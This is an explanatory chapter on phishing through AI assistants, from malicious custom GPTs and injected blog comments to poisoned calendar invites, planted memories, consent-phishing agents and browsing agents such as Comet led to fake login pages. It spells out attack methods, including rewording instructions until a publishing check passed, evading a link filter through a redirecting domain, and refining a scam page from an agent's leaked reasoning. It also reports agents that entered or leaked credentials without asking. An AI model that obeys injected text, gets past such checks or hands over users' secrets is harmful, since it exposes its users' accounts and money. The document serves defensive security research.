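### A game that asked for a password

An attacker can also build an assistant instead of hijacking one. In November 2023, OpenAI began letting paying subscribers make their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. The builder names the GPT, writes its instructions, and can upload files or connect it to outside servers. Other people then use it on OpenAI's website. A GPT instructed to collect passwords is an attacker-built assistant, meaning one that an attacker has made on a legitimate platform.

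Johann Rehberger, who had leaked data from Bing Chat that spring, built a malicious GPT within days. Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* describes a GPT that offered to play tic-tac-toe but first asked the player for personal details. According to SecurityWeek, it asked for an email address for a "personalized experience" and a password as part of a "security process". The GPT then sent whatever the player typed to Rehberger's server in the web address of a hidden image. In a later demonstration with a volunteer, the server received the details of the conversation.

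OpenAI's publishing check rejected the first version, whose instructions contained words such as "steal" and "malicious". A slightly reworded version passed. Rehberger could then have made the GPT public, but he restricted it to people with the link to keep it out of OpenAI's planned store.

He reported the GPT to OpenAI on 13 November. Two days later OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable", and it did not answer two further messages. After he published the case in December, OpenAI introduced an early version of its link check for images. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found that the check blocked some of the hidden data transfers, and only in the web version. The check did not stop a GPT from asking for a password.

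### What changes when the attacker owns the assistant

Someone hijacking an assistant has to get text into the model's context and then get the model to follow it. For the builder of a custom GPT, the first step is already done and the second is much easier, because the builder's instructions are in the context from the start of every conversation, in the place meant for the operator's instructions. The model may still refuse to ask for a password because of its safety training, but the builder doesn't need it to confuse a stranger's text with its operator's.

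The attacker also doesn't have to guess what the user will ask. A new chat with a malicious GPT starts with the same instructions, so the user has to stop using that GPT to escape them. In Bing Chat, resetting the chat on a clean page was enough to get rid of the data pirate.

It is also easier to get the secret out, because GPTs can have "actions", which send data to servers the builder has chosen. In *GPT in Sheep's Clothing*, Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024) used an action in a GPT that posed as a source of psychological help. When the user asked for a private conversation, the GPT appeared to agree and sent the message to the researchers' server. ChatGPT asked for permission before it connected to the server, but the researchers expected few people to open the request and look at the data, because people trust OpenAI's platform. They did not test this on users.

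In *Opening A Pandora's Box*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built a GPT that offered to find code on GitHub, a site where anyone can publish software. While the GPT was running, ChatGPT displayed only the site's main address, github.com, so even a user who looked couldn't see that the GPT was opening a page the attacker had picked.

Antebi and colleagues also made a GPT that posed as an IT expert. When a user asked it for help logging in to Discord, a chat service, it replied with a link labelled as Discord login support that led to an imitation of the login page. To the user, this looks almost the same as the attack on Copilot, in which a question about reaching a site also produced a phishing link. But the Copilot attack used a stranger's message to hijack a genuine product, while this GPT was working as its builder intended.

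Building a malicious GPT has disadvantages for an attacker compared with hijacking a workplace assistant. Users have to find the GPT and decide to use it, and it doesn't come with access to their mail and files. Microsoft 365 Copilot already has access to an employee's name, role and manager. It also works alongside accounts that the employee signs in to every day, so a login page attracts little attention, whereas a GPT that plays tic-tac-toe has no obvious reason to ask for a password.

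The attacker can benefit from the platform's reputation. In January 2024 an anonymous builder could share a GPT only by link, and could not list it in OpenAI's store. But Antebi and colleagues note that anonymous GPTs looked so similar to listed ones that users might think they came from the store.

A vendor can act more easily against an assistant built by an attacker than against one hijacked by an email, because it holds the attacker's complete instructions and can inspect them before anyone uses the product. It can also remove the assistant for every user at once. OpenAI could try to trace the builder of a malicious GPT through the subscription's payment details, though these might be false. When an email hijacks a genuine assistant, the vendor has no malicious product to remove. It has to change how the assistant handles text from strangers while still letting it read the user's mail.

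Antebi and colleagues tested two ways of using ChatGPT to inspect malicious GPTs. When they gave it transcripts of the conversations and asked whether anything was wrong, it caught the GPTs that gave dangerous code or advice but missed the ones that stole information. When they gave it the GPTs' instructions, files and actions instead, it identified every attack. However, they tested only GPTs they had made themselves, and Rehberger had already shown that a builder could reword instructions until OpenAI's check accepted them.

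Later in 2024, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* examined 119,274 published GPTs and 4,592 actions, and found several actions that collected passwords, which OpenAI's rules prohibit. This doesn't prove theft, since a careless developer might ask for a password just to connect a user to a real service. But users could rarely tell the difference from the privacy policies, because only 5.8 percent of the actions clearly disclosed the data they collected.

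## Comments, calendar invitations and attacker-built agents in 2025

Attackers targeting a workplace copilot needed some connection to the victim, such as an account in the same Slack workspace or at least an email address. In 2025 researchers showed that a comment under a blog post could reach people the attacker knew nothing about. They also showed that an injection could persist after the conversation ended, because assistants had begun to save notes about their users.

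### A comment under a blog post

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven weaknesses and techniques that the security company found in ChatGPT and combines them into several attacks, including phishing. The researchers set up blogs with dummy articles and left instructions for the assistant in the comments. When they asked ChatGPT to summarise a post, it read the comment along with the article and ended its summary with a link to the attacker's site.

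In 2023, Greshake had proposed putting injections in comments, although other readers can usually see them. That matters less when the victim wants a summary, because people ask for summaries to avoid reading the page. Tenable points out that an attacker could post the same text under articles on many popular blogs and news sites. Tenable's researchers used only their own blogs, so they did not test whether such a comment would get past a newspaper's moderators.

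Tenable's demonstration ends when the link appears on the screen. Tenable doesn't describe a login form on the linked site or a user who filled one in.

### What a separate browsing model protects

Tenable concluded from its experiments that ChatGPT sends the blog's address to a second model, SearchGPT, which reads the page and writes an answer. ChatGPT sometimes adapts that answer to the user's question and sometimes passes it on unchanged.

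SearchGPT receives very little information about the user. It gets neither the conversation so far nor the "memories" that ChatGPT saves from past conversations. By default, ChatGPT saves facts as memories and adds them to its standing instructions in later conversations. In one of Tenable's examples, the user had a saved memory asking for emojis in replies, but SearchGPT's answer contained none.

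Tenable found ChatGPT "extremely susceptible" to prompt injection while browsing. SearchGPT reads the strangers' text but is kept separate from sensitive user data. This limits the damage, because a hijacked SearchGPT can't leak a home address that it never received.

But a phishing attack doesn't need that data. SearchGPT can show the user a link in its answers, and the user would then enter the password on the phishing page.

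The researchers also found a way to leak the user's stored memories. SearchGPT's answer becomes part of the conversation, which ChatGPT rereads before each new reply. The researchers had SearchGPT end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT, which followed them once the user sent another message. A bug in how the website displayed text hid these instructions from the user. ChatGPT, unlike SearchGPT, has access to memories, so it could then leak them through the addresses of images.

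### Pages that wait for a question

In the blog attack, the user picks the page, but ChatGPT also searches the web by itself when a question seems to need it. The search returns a list of sites with short extracts, and if the extracts don't contain the answer, ChatGPT opens some of the sites.

Tenable's researchers built a site with jokes about their own team, the "LLM Ninjas", and waited for search engines to list it. The site showed instructions only to OpenAI's software, so Bing and human visitors saw a harmless page. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, it found the site and followed the instructions.

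The researchers had chosen an obscure name to narrow the search results, which made the test easy. A page about mortgage rates would have to compete with thousands of others. In a March 2025 advisory, *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection*, Tenable says an attacker could write a site to match a particular question and then raise its search ranking.

Controlling the answers to rare questions might be enough for phishing. Someone who asks how to sign in to a small pension fund expects a login page and has little to compare the answer with. Bargury's attack on Copilot relied on a similar expectation, but he had to get a message to a chosen victim and guess what that person would ask. Here the attacker chooses the question and can target anyone who asks it.

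Tenable found a third method of attack that needs neither a comment nor a search. An attacker could put a question in the address of a link to ChatGPT's website. As soon as someone clicked the link, ChatGPT submitted the question as if the user had typed it. Checking the address first would not have helped much, because the link really did lead to ChatGPT's website.

OpenAI's first fix reached all users by 30 April 2025, according to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), but a week later Tenable found that the problem persisted. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI reported new protections against automatic submission.

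### How the link check worked, and what it missed

A link that SearchGPT wrote still had to pass OpenAI's link check before the user could see it. OpenAI had introduced an early version for images after Rehberger's password-collecting GPT of 2023, and by the time of Tenable's research the check covered ordinary links too. ChatGPT's website sent each address in a reply to OpenAI's servers, which classified it as safe or unsafe, and ChatGPT left out the unsafe links.

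OpenAI kept the check's rules private, but Tenable worked out from the outside that the check considered the reputation of the domain, the subdomain and any extra data attached to the address, as well as the conversation. The check always approved addresses on one large, reputable domain that also forwards visitors to other websites, so an attacker's link could pass and still open the attacker's page.

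Tenable reported this to OpenAI on 10 December 2024. According to its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, Tenable asked for an update six times over the following three months, and the problem was still unresolved when the advisory came out. In July 2025 OpenAI told Tenable that it had improved the check.

The improvement does not seem to have stopped the phishing attack. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and *HackedGPT* includes screenshots of the phishing link in summaries from both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Tenable also shows two other attacks working on GPT-5. One uses a page that ChatGPT finds when a user asks an ordinary question, and the other leaks private data after a follow-up message. Tenable shows an attack through saved memories only on GPT-4o, which it used for most of its research.

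OpenAI had fixed some of the weaknesses by the day of publication, but it is unclear which ones still worked. Tenable says in TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* that "several" remained active in ChatGPT-5, but doesn't name them. The screenshots are undated, so they show only that the phishing link got through at some point after GPT-5's release.

In January 2026, OpenAI described a check that allows only exact web addresses already known to be public. This check is much weaker against phishing than against data leaks, because a phishing page can have the same address for every victim. Once OpenAI's crawler has recorded that address, the check would presumably let it through.

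OpenAI also argues that warning users about every unfamiliar site would cause frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

### A calendar title and a word of thanks

Google's Gemini was open to a similar attack through the user's calendar. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, put instructions in the title of a meeting and invited the victim to it. They tested the attack on their own accounts and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August.

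Nothing happened when the invitation arrived. Later the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and it read the invitation's title along with the rest of the calendar. When the user thanked it, Gemini recommended investing in a project on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and linked to the project's page.

Like ChatGPT, Gemini isolated the components that read outside text. Its main model planned the work and passed tasks to specialised components for the calendar, mail or smart-home devices. Each component worked in its own context and returned only its output to the main model. But the calendar component's output was a list of events, which included the malicious title. In both products, outside text got past the isolation as part of a component's normal output.

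The study's more dramatic attacks opened window shutters and started a Zoom call. According to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), delaying these actions until the user replied with thanks got around Gemini's safeguards, a technique Rehberger had shown in February 2024. Showing a link requires no such action, but the delay could still help a phisher by making the attack harder to trace, as in Rehberger's test on Bing Chat.

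The study did not include a phishing page. The researchers argue that an attacker could replace the Kickstarter link with one to a site that collects passwords or card numbers, and that people would trust it more in Gemini than in a text message. Because Kickstarter is a real, well-known site, the demonstration does not show whether Gemini would have displayed a link to an unknown domain. Google had a filter for suspicious addresses, but Nassi and colleagues say the company's defences were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

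Google and the researchers also disagree about how easily a stranger could get the invitation into a calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers assumed that most people keep the default. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings. The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked through the subject of an email or the title of a shared document.

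### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method for rating cyber risks in cars. They graded each of their attacks for impact and likelihood, then used a table to combine the two grades into one of six ratings, from "very low" to "critical". They rated 73 percent of the threats as high or worse.

The researchers rated phishing "very high", the second-highest level. They considered its impact on privacy critical, because people might give away passwords and card details, but its financial impact only moderate, because they said card payments above 200 dollars need a PIN in many countries. That reasoning applies better to a stolen card than to a stolen card number, which a thief can use online.

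The likelihood grade is the average of six scores, including the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs. Nearly all the attacks were graded "very likely". Phishing was graded only "likely" because the victim has to type something in, which gave it a score of zero for user interaction. The grade therefore measures how easy the attack is to attempt, not how many people would enter a password.

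The researchers thought the risk of phishing would fall to "medium" if Google adopted a set of measures they proposed but had not tested. One measure compares the assistant's reply with the reply it would have given without the outside data. This suits the attack well, because a response to "thanks" shouldn't change with what is in the calendar. It would be less useful against Tenable's blog comment, because without the blog there is no summary to compare.

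### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences. It then required users to confirm more of Gemini's sensitive actions, improved its filter for suspicious links and added a classifier to catch injected instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check that the defences worked.

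The link filter and the classifier matter most against phishing. Asking for confirmation can stop Gemini from opening a window, but users don't have to approve a reply that contains a link.

Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed their demonstrations. Wen told WIRED that the company took the vulnerabilities "extremely seriously" and that the research had sped up its defences. He also said that criminals had not exploited these flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

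In January 2026 the security company Miggo revealed another attack that started with the description of a calendar event. When the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new event. The attacker could read that event in many companies' calendars, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026).

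This attack stole data Gemini could already see rather than phishing the user, and Google has since blocked it. Miggo's head of research said in Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) that the attack had worked despite the changes Google made after the 2025 study.

Nassi and colleagues had also expected attacks through incoming notifications, which some phones summarise automatically. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June that injections in Android notifications could take over Gemini (*Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*).

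### Instructions that stay in memory

A user of Bing Chat could get rid of the data pirate by starting a new conversation on a page without the injected instructions. This doesn't work if the instructions are in an assistant's saved memories, because the assistant reads those at the start of every new conversation.

Tenable used SearchGPT's answer to make ChatGPT save a memory instructing it to include the user's private information in the address of an image or link in every later reply, so the leak continued across conversations and days. Tenable's advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, says OpenAI had not fixed this by the time of publication. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that a shared file could also plant lasting rules in ChatGPT's memory, until OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025. For Gemini, Nassi and colleagues relied on an earlier demonstration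 by Rehberger without repeating it.

None of these researchers planted a memory that produced phishing links, but doing so would be a small step. A false memory could name a fake site as the user's bank or the company's help desk, and the assistant might recommend it weeks later, in a conversation with no trace of the page the memory came from. The link would still have to pass any check on addresses.

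Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts in which 31 companies tried to make assistants remember them. Most people would encounter such a prompt through a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made tools make these buttons easy to add to a website.

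Every case involved a real business, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. It counted attempts and says only that their success varied between assistants and over time. Two of its observations are still relevant to phishing. One prompt promoted a domain that people could easily confuse with a well-known site. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that remembers a site as authoritative may also trust the site's comments, which anyone can write, though the company did not test this.

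Most assistants let users view and delete their saved memories. Microsoft advises users to look for entries they don't remember creating, and to clear the memory from time to time if they have clicked on suspicious links. Few users are likely to do this unprompted, because a planted memory has no visible effect until it changes an answer.

### A login button that asks for consent

Attackers can also gain access to an account without asking for a password. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (October 2025) describes an attacker-built agent that does this on Microsoft's own website. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build agents and share them on a demonstration page that has a genuine Microsoft address and looks much like Microsoft's own Copilot. As with the custom GPT of 2023, the attacker writes the agent's instructions, so does not need an injection.

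The attack abuses OAuth, a standard way to give an app access to an account without giving it the password. Suppose a scheduling app needs to read someone's calendar. The user signs in on the calendar company's real website, sees a list of the permissions the app requests, and accepts. The company then issues an access token, a string of characters that the app sends instead of a password whenever it reads the calendar.

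In consent phishing, the app belongs to the attacker. In Datadog's demonstration, the attack went as follows.

1. The attacker built an agent and connected its "Login" button to an app of their own.
2. The victim followed a link to the agent's page and pressed the button.
3. Microsoft's real consent screen listed the permissions, and the victim accepted.
4. A Microsoft service displayed a number, which the victim copied into the chat to finish signing in.
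5. The agent received the token, sent it to the attacker's server and went on chatting normally.

Copying a number into the chat is a standard part of signing in to these agents. Microsoft's servers sent the token directly to the attacker's, so it left no trace in the victim's web traffic. The attacker could use the token to do whatever the victim had accepted in the permissions request, such as reading and sending the victim's email.

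The usual advice to check a page's address does not help here, because the agent's page and the sign-in page both have genuine Microsoft addresses. TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* includes multi-factor authentication in its list of defences. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and protects an account after someone steals the password. But in this attack the victim completes the second check on the real site and then grants the access. A careful user could notice the problem only at the consent screen, by asking why a chatbot needs permission to send mail on their behalf.

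In July 2025 Microsoft changed its default policy so that ordinary users could no longer give an app access to all their files and sites without an administrator's approval. They could still give an app registered inside their own organisation access to their email, chats, calendars and notes. To exploit this, an attacker first needed an account in that organisation, which by default was enough to register an app. Microsoft announced a further change for late October, after which notes would be the only one of these four that users could still approve.

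Administrators who manage applications remained exposed, because the policy doesn't apply to them. They can approve any of these permissions for any app, including one registered by an outsider. An attacker with no access to the company could therefore target an administrator and request far broader permissions than an ordinary employee could grant. Datadog advises companies to adopt a stricter consent policy, stop ordinary users from registering apps, and watch their logs for unusual approvals and changes to an agent's sign-in process.

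Attackers could still use the agent for phishing under stricter consent rules, because they can set the "Login" button to open any web address, including an ordinary phishing page instead of the consent screen. The victim would reach that page from a Microsoft website, by pressing a button that appears to belong to Copilot.

TechRadar reported that Microsoft regarded CoPhish as social engineering but acknowledged the problem. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* reports that the company planned to address it. The word "campaign" in the title is misleading, because Datadog demonstrated the attack with a test account and reported no victims.

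## Browsing agents that bring users to fake login pages

The victim of the Copilot attack had to click a link, but a browsing agent can open a fake login page itself and then ask the user to sign in. Few users would find this odd, because companies design these agents to stop at login pages.

### Why agents stop at a login

OpenAI released a browsing agent called Operator to some paying customers in January 2025. It had its own browser on a remote computer, where it looked at screenshots of web pages and clicked, scrolled and typed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator was trained to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Operator took no screenshots while the user was in control, so the model didn't see the password.

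This design is sensible because a password that never enters the model's context can't leak from it later. OpenAI also required users to watch the agent work on sensitive sites such as email and banking, and added a second model that looked for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task.

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025 and kept the login handoff. In its help page *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI told people to avoid typing passwords into messages and to take over the browser instead. For the browser in its newer desktop app, OpenAI says more firmly that credentials belong in the browser and never in the chat. A user who knows this rule can recognise a password request in the chat as suspicious, because a genuine agent has no reason to make one. The rule does not help against a phishing page, because the page opens in the browser, where OpenAI tells people to type their passwords.

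Google's auto browse has let Gemini carry out tasks in a tab of the user's own Chrome browser since January 2026. According to 9to5Google (2026), the tab has a glow around it, a side panel lists each step, and the user has to press the final button to buy something. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists completing a payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account among the steps that Gemini may hand back to the user. With the user's permission, Google's password manager can sign Gemini in to a site without revealing the password to it. A related agent, Gemini Spark, sometimes uses a remote browser, where the task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over.

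Being asked to log in is a normal part of using a browsing agent. Even a request that seems unnecessary is weak evidence that the agent has been hijacked. Google warns that Gemini may ask the user to take over a step it could normally do itself.

### What the user still sees of the address

A user who takes over from the agent can normally still read the page's address. Auto browse works in an ordinary Chrome tab, with the address bar in its usual place. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company's current agent lets the user review the address and a preview of the login form before entering anything.

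Someone who opens a phishing email might notice the sender's strange address or check the link before clicking. If an agent reads the email and follows the link, the user misses these clues. They may not even have been watching, since Chrome lets people visit other sites while Gemini works and notifies them when it needs help. Someone who responds to that notification finds a familiar-looking login form in the middle of a task they gave the agent.

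### The false email from Wells Fargo

In August 2025, Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, published experiments testing what an agent does when a login page is fake. It tested Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity with an assistant that can click links and complete tasks on its own. Guardio said no other publicly available browser could do this at the time.

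For the bank test in *Scamlexity*, Guardio's researchers wrote a simple email in which they posed as an investment manager at the American bank Wells Fargo. They sent it from a new account at ProtonMail, a public email service that no bank would use to contact customers. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns browsers about dangerous sites, had not flagged the page.

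Comet marked the email as a to-do item from the bank and opened the link without checking the address. It then treated the fake login page as genuine, asked the user to enter their credentials and helped fill in the form.

Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* describes a worse result, in which Comet itself entered a bank username and password. Guardio's report doesn't support this. It doesn't specify which parts of the form Comet helped with, but it says Comet asked the user for the credentials, so the user could still have refused.

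Guardio overstates its own result in a smaller way when it says that the human never had the chance to question the domain. The user had not seen the sender or the link, but the fake page was open in their browser, and they could have checked its address before typing.

The email and the page were an ordinary scam aimed at a person, and Comet treated it as genuine. They contained no injected instructions, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would not have caught them. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (December 2025) called indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsing agents. That may well be right, but agents also need protection against older threats such as ordinary phishing.

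The bank test shows that an agent can bring a user to a phishing page and ask them to log in. Guardio describes a single sequence of events and doesn't report how often Comet behaved this way. As in the earlier demonstrations, the researchers played the user themselves.

### Three outcomes at a fake shop

In its other test of an ordinary scam, Guardio used Lovable, a service that builds websites from a written description, to make a fake online shop imitating the American retailer Walmart. The researchers opened the site in Comet and asked for an Apple Watch. In the run that Guardio describes in most detail, Comet found the watch, put it in the basket, and completed the purchase with the address and card details saved in the browser, without asking for confirmation.

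The researchers ran this test several times. In some runs Comet detected something suspicious and refused, in others it paused and asked the user to complete the checkout by hand, and in others it gave the card details to the fake shop. Guardio doesn't say how many runs there were or how often each result occurred, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

Of these outcomes, only the refusal protects the user. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to finish the checkout, which looks cautious. At a fake shop, though, the agent has by then chosen the goods and led the user to a form that will send their card number to a criminal. When an agent hands over a login page, the website still receives whatever the user types, even though the model doesn't see it.

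A third test in the same report did use an injection. The user asked Comet to deal with a message that claimed to link to blood test results from their doctor, and the link led to a page with a fake CAPTCHA. Comet should have stopped and asked the user to take over. Instead, because of hidden text on the page, it treated the CAPTCHA as one it could complete itself and clicked a button that downloaded a file, which the researchers had made harmless.

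In that test, the injection removed the handoff. This suggests that a handoff is not very reliable if it depends only on the model's decision to stop, since text on a page can influence that decision.

### A login link on a genuine website

These failures need different defences. An agent that falls for an ordinary scam needs to be better at recognising fake sites. An agent that follows injected text and asks its user for a secret needs to be made to ignore such text, and until then the user can still refuse. If an agent gives away stored secrets without asking, the user has no chance to refuse, so the most dependable protection is to limit what the agent can access.

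The clearest example of injected text making a browser's assistant send its user to a fake login page comes from the security company Cato Networks. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, put instructions in a link to a genuine website, after the # sign in the address. Browsers don't send this part of the address to the website, so the site's owner can't see the instructions. But the assistants in Comet, Microsoft Edge and Chrome received the full address as part of their context.

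In the credential test, the user followed such a link to the real site and asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what new services the bank offered. The assistant replied with a login link to the attacker's site and presented it as a security step. A user who checked the address bar before clicking that link would have seen the real site's address.

Comet displayed the link as the attacker had written it. Edge did too, but asked for confirmation when the user clicked. Chrome often turned the link into a Google search, which made it less dangerous but still misleading. The same instructions did not work on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome or on ChatGPT Atlas, a browser OpenAI had recently released, and Simonovich doesn't explain why.

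Simonovich argues that people's trust in the site and the assistant makes this attack far more likely to succeed than traditional phishing. That is plausible, but the tests used demonstration websites and did not measure how people respond.

Microsoft reported a fix on 27 October 2025. Perplexity's bug-reporting service at first closed the case because it saw no security impact. Perplexity later rated the problem critical and completed its fix on 18 November. Google classified the behaviour as intended and of low severity, as it had done with the false password alert in Gmail. It had not changed the behaviour when Cato published its findings a week after Perplexity's fix.

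In this attack the assistant only displayed a link. Under the same kind of injection, an agent could presumably open the fake page itself and ask the user to take over. Neither Simonovich nor Guardio tested that combination. But in another of Simonovich's tests, Comet sent a user's account details to the attacker's server in the background, without asking the user for anything.

### A scam page rewritten until Comet accepted it

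*AgenticBlabbering*, Guardio's second study of Comet, came out in March 2026 and again dealt with an ordinary scam. An imagined user receives an invoice from a pet shop they don't remember buying from, and asks Comet to log in to their account and submit a refund form. The login page is fake, and the refund form doesn't exist.

The researchers had noticed that Comet's messages to Perplexity's servers contained far more than the user saw in the chat, including Comet's reasons for distrusting a page. They built a program that read these reasons, revised the scam page to address them, and tested the new version on Comet.

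The first page was deliberately terrible, and Comet warned that it looked like phishing. It also rejected the second and third versions, with increasingly specific objections. On the fourth attempt, Comet entered credentials and private details and reported that it had submitted the refund request. The process took less than four minutes.

In the bank test, Comet asked the user for the password, whereas in this test the user had told Comet to log in and it did so on the wrong website. Guardio doesn't explain where Comet got the credentials, but the user had no further chance to look at the page before Comet submitted them.

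Guardio describes a simple AI agent that edits a web page after each rejection. This would be easier for a criminal to copy than a generative adversarial network, a method in which two neural networks improve by competing. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Guardio had fed Comet's messages into such a network, but Guardio uses the term as a comparison.

Guardio also claims that a scam refined in this way will work on everyone who uses the same agent. An attacker could refine the scam privately, on their own copy of the browser, before approaching any victims. But Guardio reports only one successful run and doesn't say whether the finished page worked a second time. In Guardio's shop test the year before, Comet reacted to the same website in three different ways. A page that succeeds once may fail with many users, although an attacker with enough potential victims could accept that failure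 rate.

The researchers advise vendors to make an agent stop without explaining exactly why. This would make the attacker's work harder, but an honest user whose agent refuses to log in to a pet shop's site would want to know what is wrong with the page, especially if they would otherwise visit it themselves. Vendors could reduce the problem by keeping the detailed reasoning on their own servers and giving the user a short warning.

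### Agents that give away secrets without asking

An AI browser can reach a lot of a user's data without asking for a password. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists the data at stake in Comet as the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data on the user's computer. Cookies include session tokens, so the agent can usually open the user's email if they have signed in to it.

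In June 2026 the security company LayerX reported that it had made six agents copy login details from an account the user was already signed in to. The agents were Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The user asked the agent to complete a puzzle on a web page. The page presented the puzzle as a game where the usual rules did not apply, and made copying the login details one of the moves.

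The details were SSH credentials, which programmers use to log in to remote computers. LayerX had put them in a plain text file in the user's work GitHub account for the test. None of the six agents objected or asked the user first.

LayerX tested one file that the agents could open and read. The Next Web's headline, *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, makes the result sound broader, as if the agents had revealed the passwords people save in their browsers. LayerX argues that an attacker could have sent the agents to any other page in the user's session, such as an email inbox or an internal company site. That seems likely, though it would depend on each product's restrictions.

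The results were also months old by the time LayerX published them in June. It had notified Perplexity and OpenAI in October 2025 and Anthropic in January 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the companies' responses. OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas, and Perplexity had closed the report without acting. Anthropic had attempted a fix that LayerX said did not work, and the three smaller companies had not replied.

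In a related University of Washington study, also published in June, researchers got one website to steal information from another through the agent in Atlas. They also found the conditions for similar attacks in Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes attacks on five AI browsers that Zenity, whose researchers had attacked Copilot in 2024, demonstrated at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In one of them, the attacker used a calendar invitation to take over Comet while the user's 1Password extension was unlocked. 1Password is a password manager, which stores a person's passwords in an encrypted vault. The attacker obtained the entire vault and locked the user out of it.

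The attack on the vault looks more efficient than phishing for one password at a time, but it needed particular conditions, including an unlocked extension that the agent could operate. Many people keep their passwords somewhere the agent can't reach, and an attacker who wants those still has to ask the users for them.

A hijacked agent can also phish people other than its user. In another Zenity demonstration, Atlas followed a link under a popular social media post. The linked page made the agent send phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp account, so the recipients would see a message from someone they knew.

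LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before they read anything in a logged-in account, and believes that a single question about copying data from GitHub would have stopped its own attack. But Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome worked even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting. It began with a request to summarise the inbox and ended with the attacker in control of several accounts. Confirmation probably helps most when the question names the specific data and destination, and when the model can't decide to skip it.

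### What the vendors changed in 2026

Some of the products in these reports no longer exist, including Atlas, which OpenAI shut down on 9 August 2026, days after Zenity's presentation. OpenAI still offers browsing agents, as the title of Bonifacic (2026), *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, indicates. The ChatGPT desktop app now has a built-in browser, and OpenAI offers a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's signed-in accounts. Atlas had let people run its agent in a logged-out mode, which limited what a hijacked agent could reach.

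OpenAI's main replacement for delegated tasks is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which runs on a separate computer and doesn't use the saved passwords, cookies or open tabs in the user's own browser. It had tighter limits at its launch in July, when it worked only on public pages and stopped a task if a site required a login. At the time, OpenAI said the browser would not accept credentials, sign in to websites or complete payments.

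Users of that version should have treated any login request from the agent as a warning sign. The restriction lasted only a few weeks, until OpenAI added a secure sign-in form on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

The new handoff has more checks than Operator's did.

1. The agent reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A separate model examines the request, and the place where the information will go, for signs of phishing.
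3. The user can review the address and a preview of the form, and can open the live website to inspect it.
4. The user enters the username, the password and any one-time code in the secure form.
5. The form passes these to the remote browser without showing the username or password to the agent's model.
6. The agent continues the task in the signed-in account.

By default, the cloud browser also asks for permission before it opens an unfamiliar website, so the user can see the address before the page loads. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve addresses that seem safe. They can also allow every site, but OpenAI advises against this. In Guardio's bank test, checks like these would have given the user two chances to notice that the site didn't belong to Wells Fargo, and would have given the reviewing model a chance to stop the request.

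The reviewing model is the most relevant change because it addresses ordinary scams as well as those that use prompt injection. OpenAI doesn't say how often this model misses a fake page, and concedes that its safeguards don't remove every risk. If the reviewing model misses a fake page, hiding the password from the agent's model doesn't protect the user, since the remote browser still sends the password to the criminal's site. The secure form might even increase the risk, because a user who knows that OpenAI checks for phishing may look less carefully at the address.

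Once the user has signed in, the session stays active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it in the settings. Users therefore see fewer login requests, which gives attackers fewer opportunities for phishing. But Notebookcheck points out that these persistent sessions are what make attacks like Zenity's dangerous. An injection that takes over the agent while it is signed in could misuse the account without the password.

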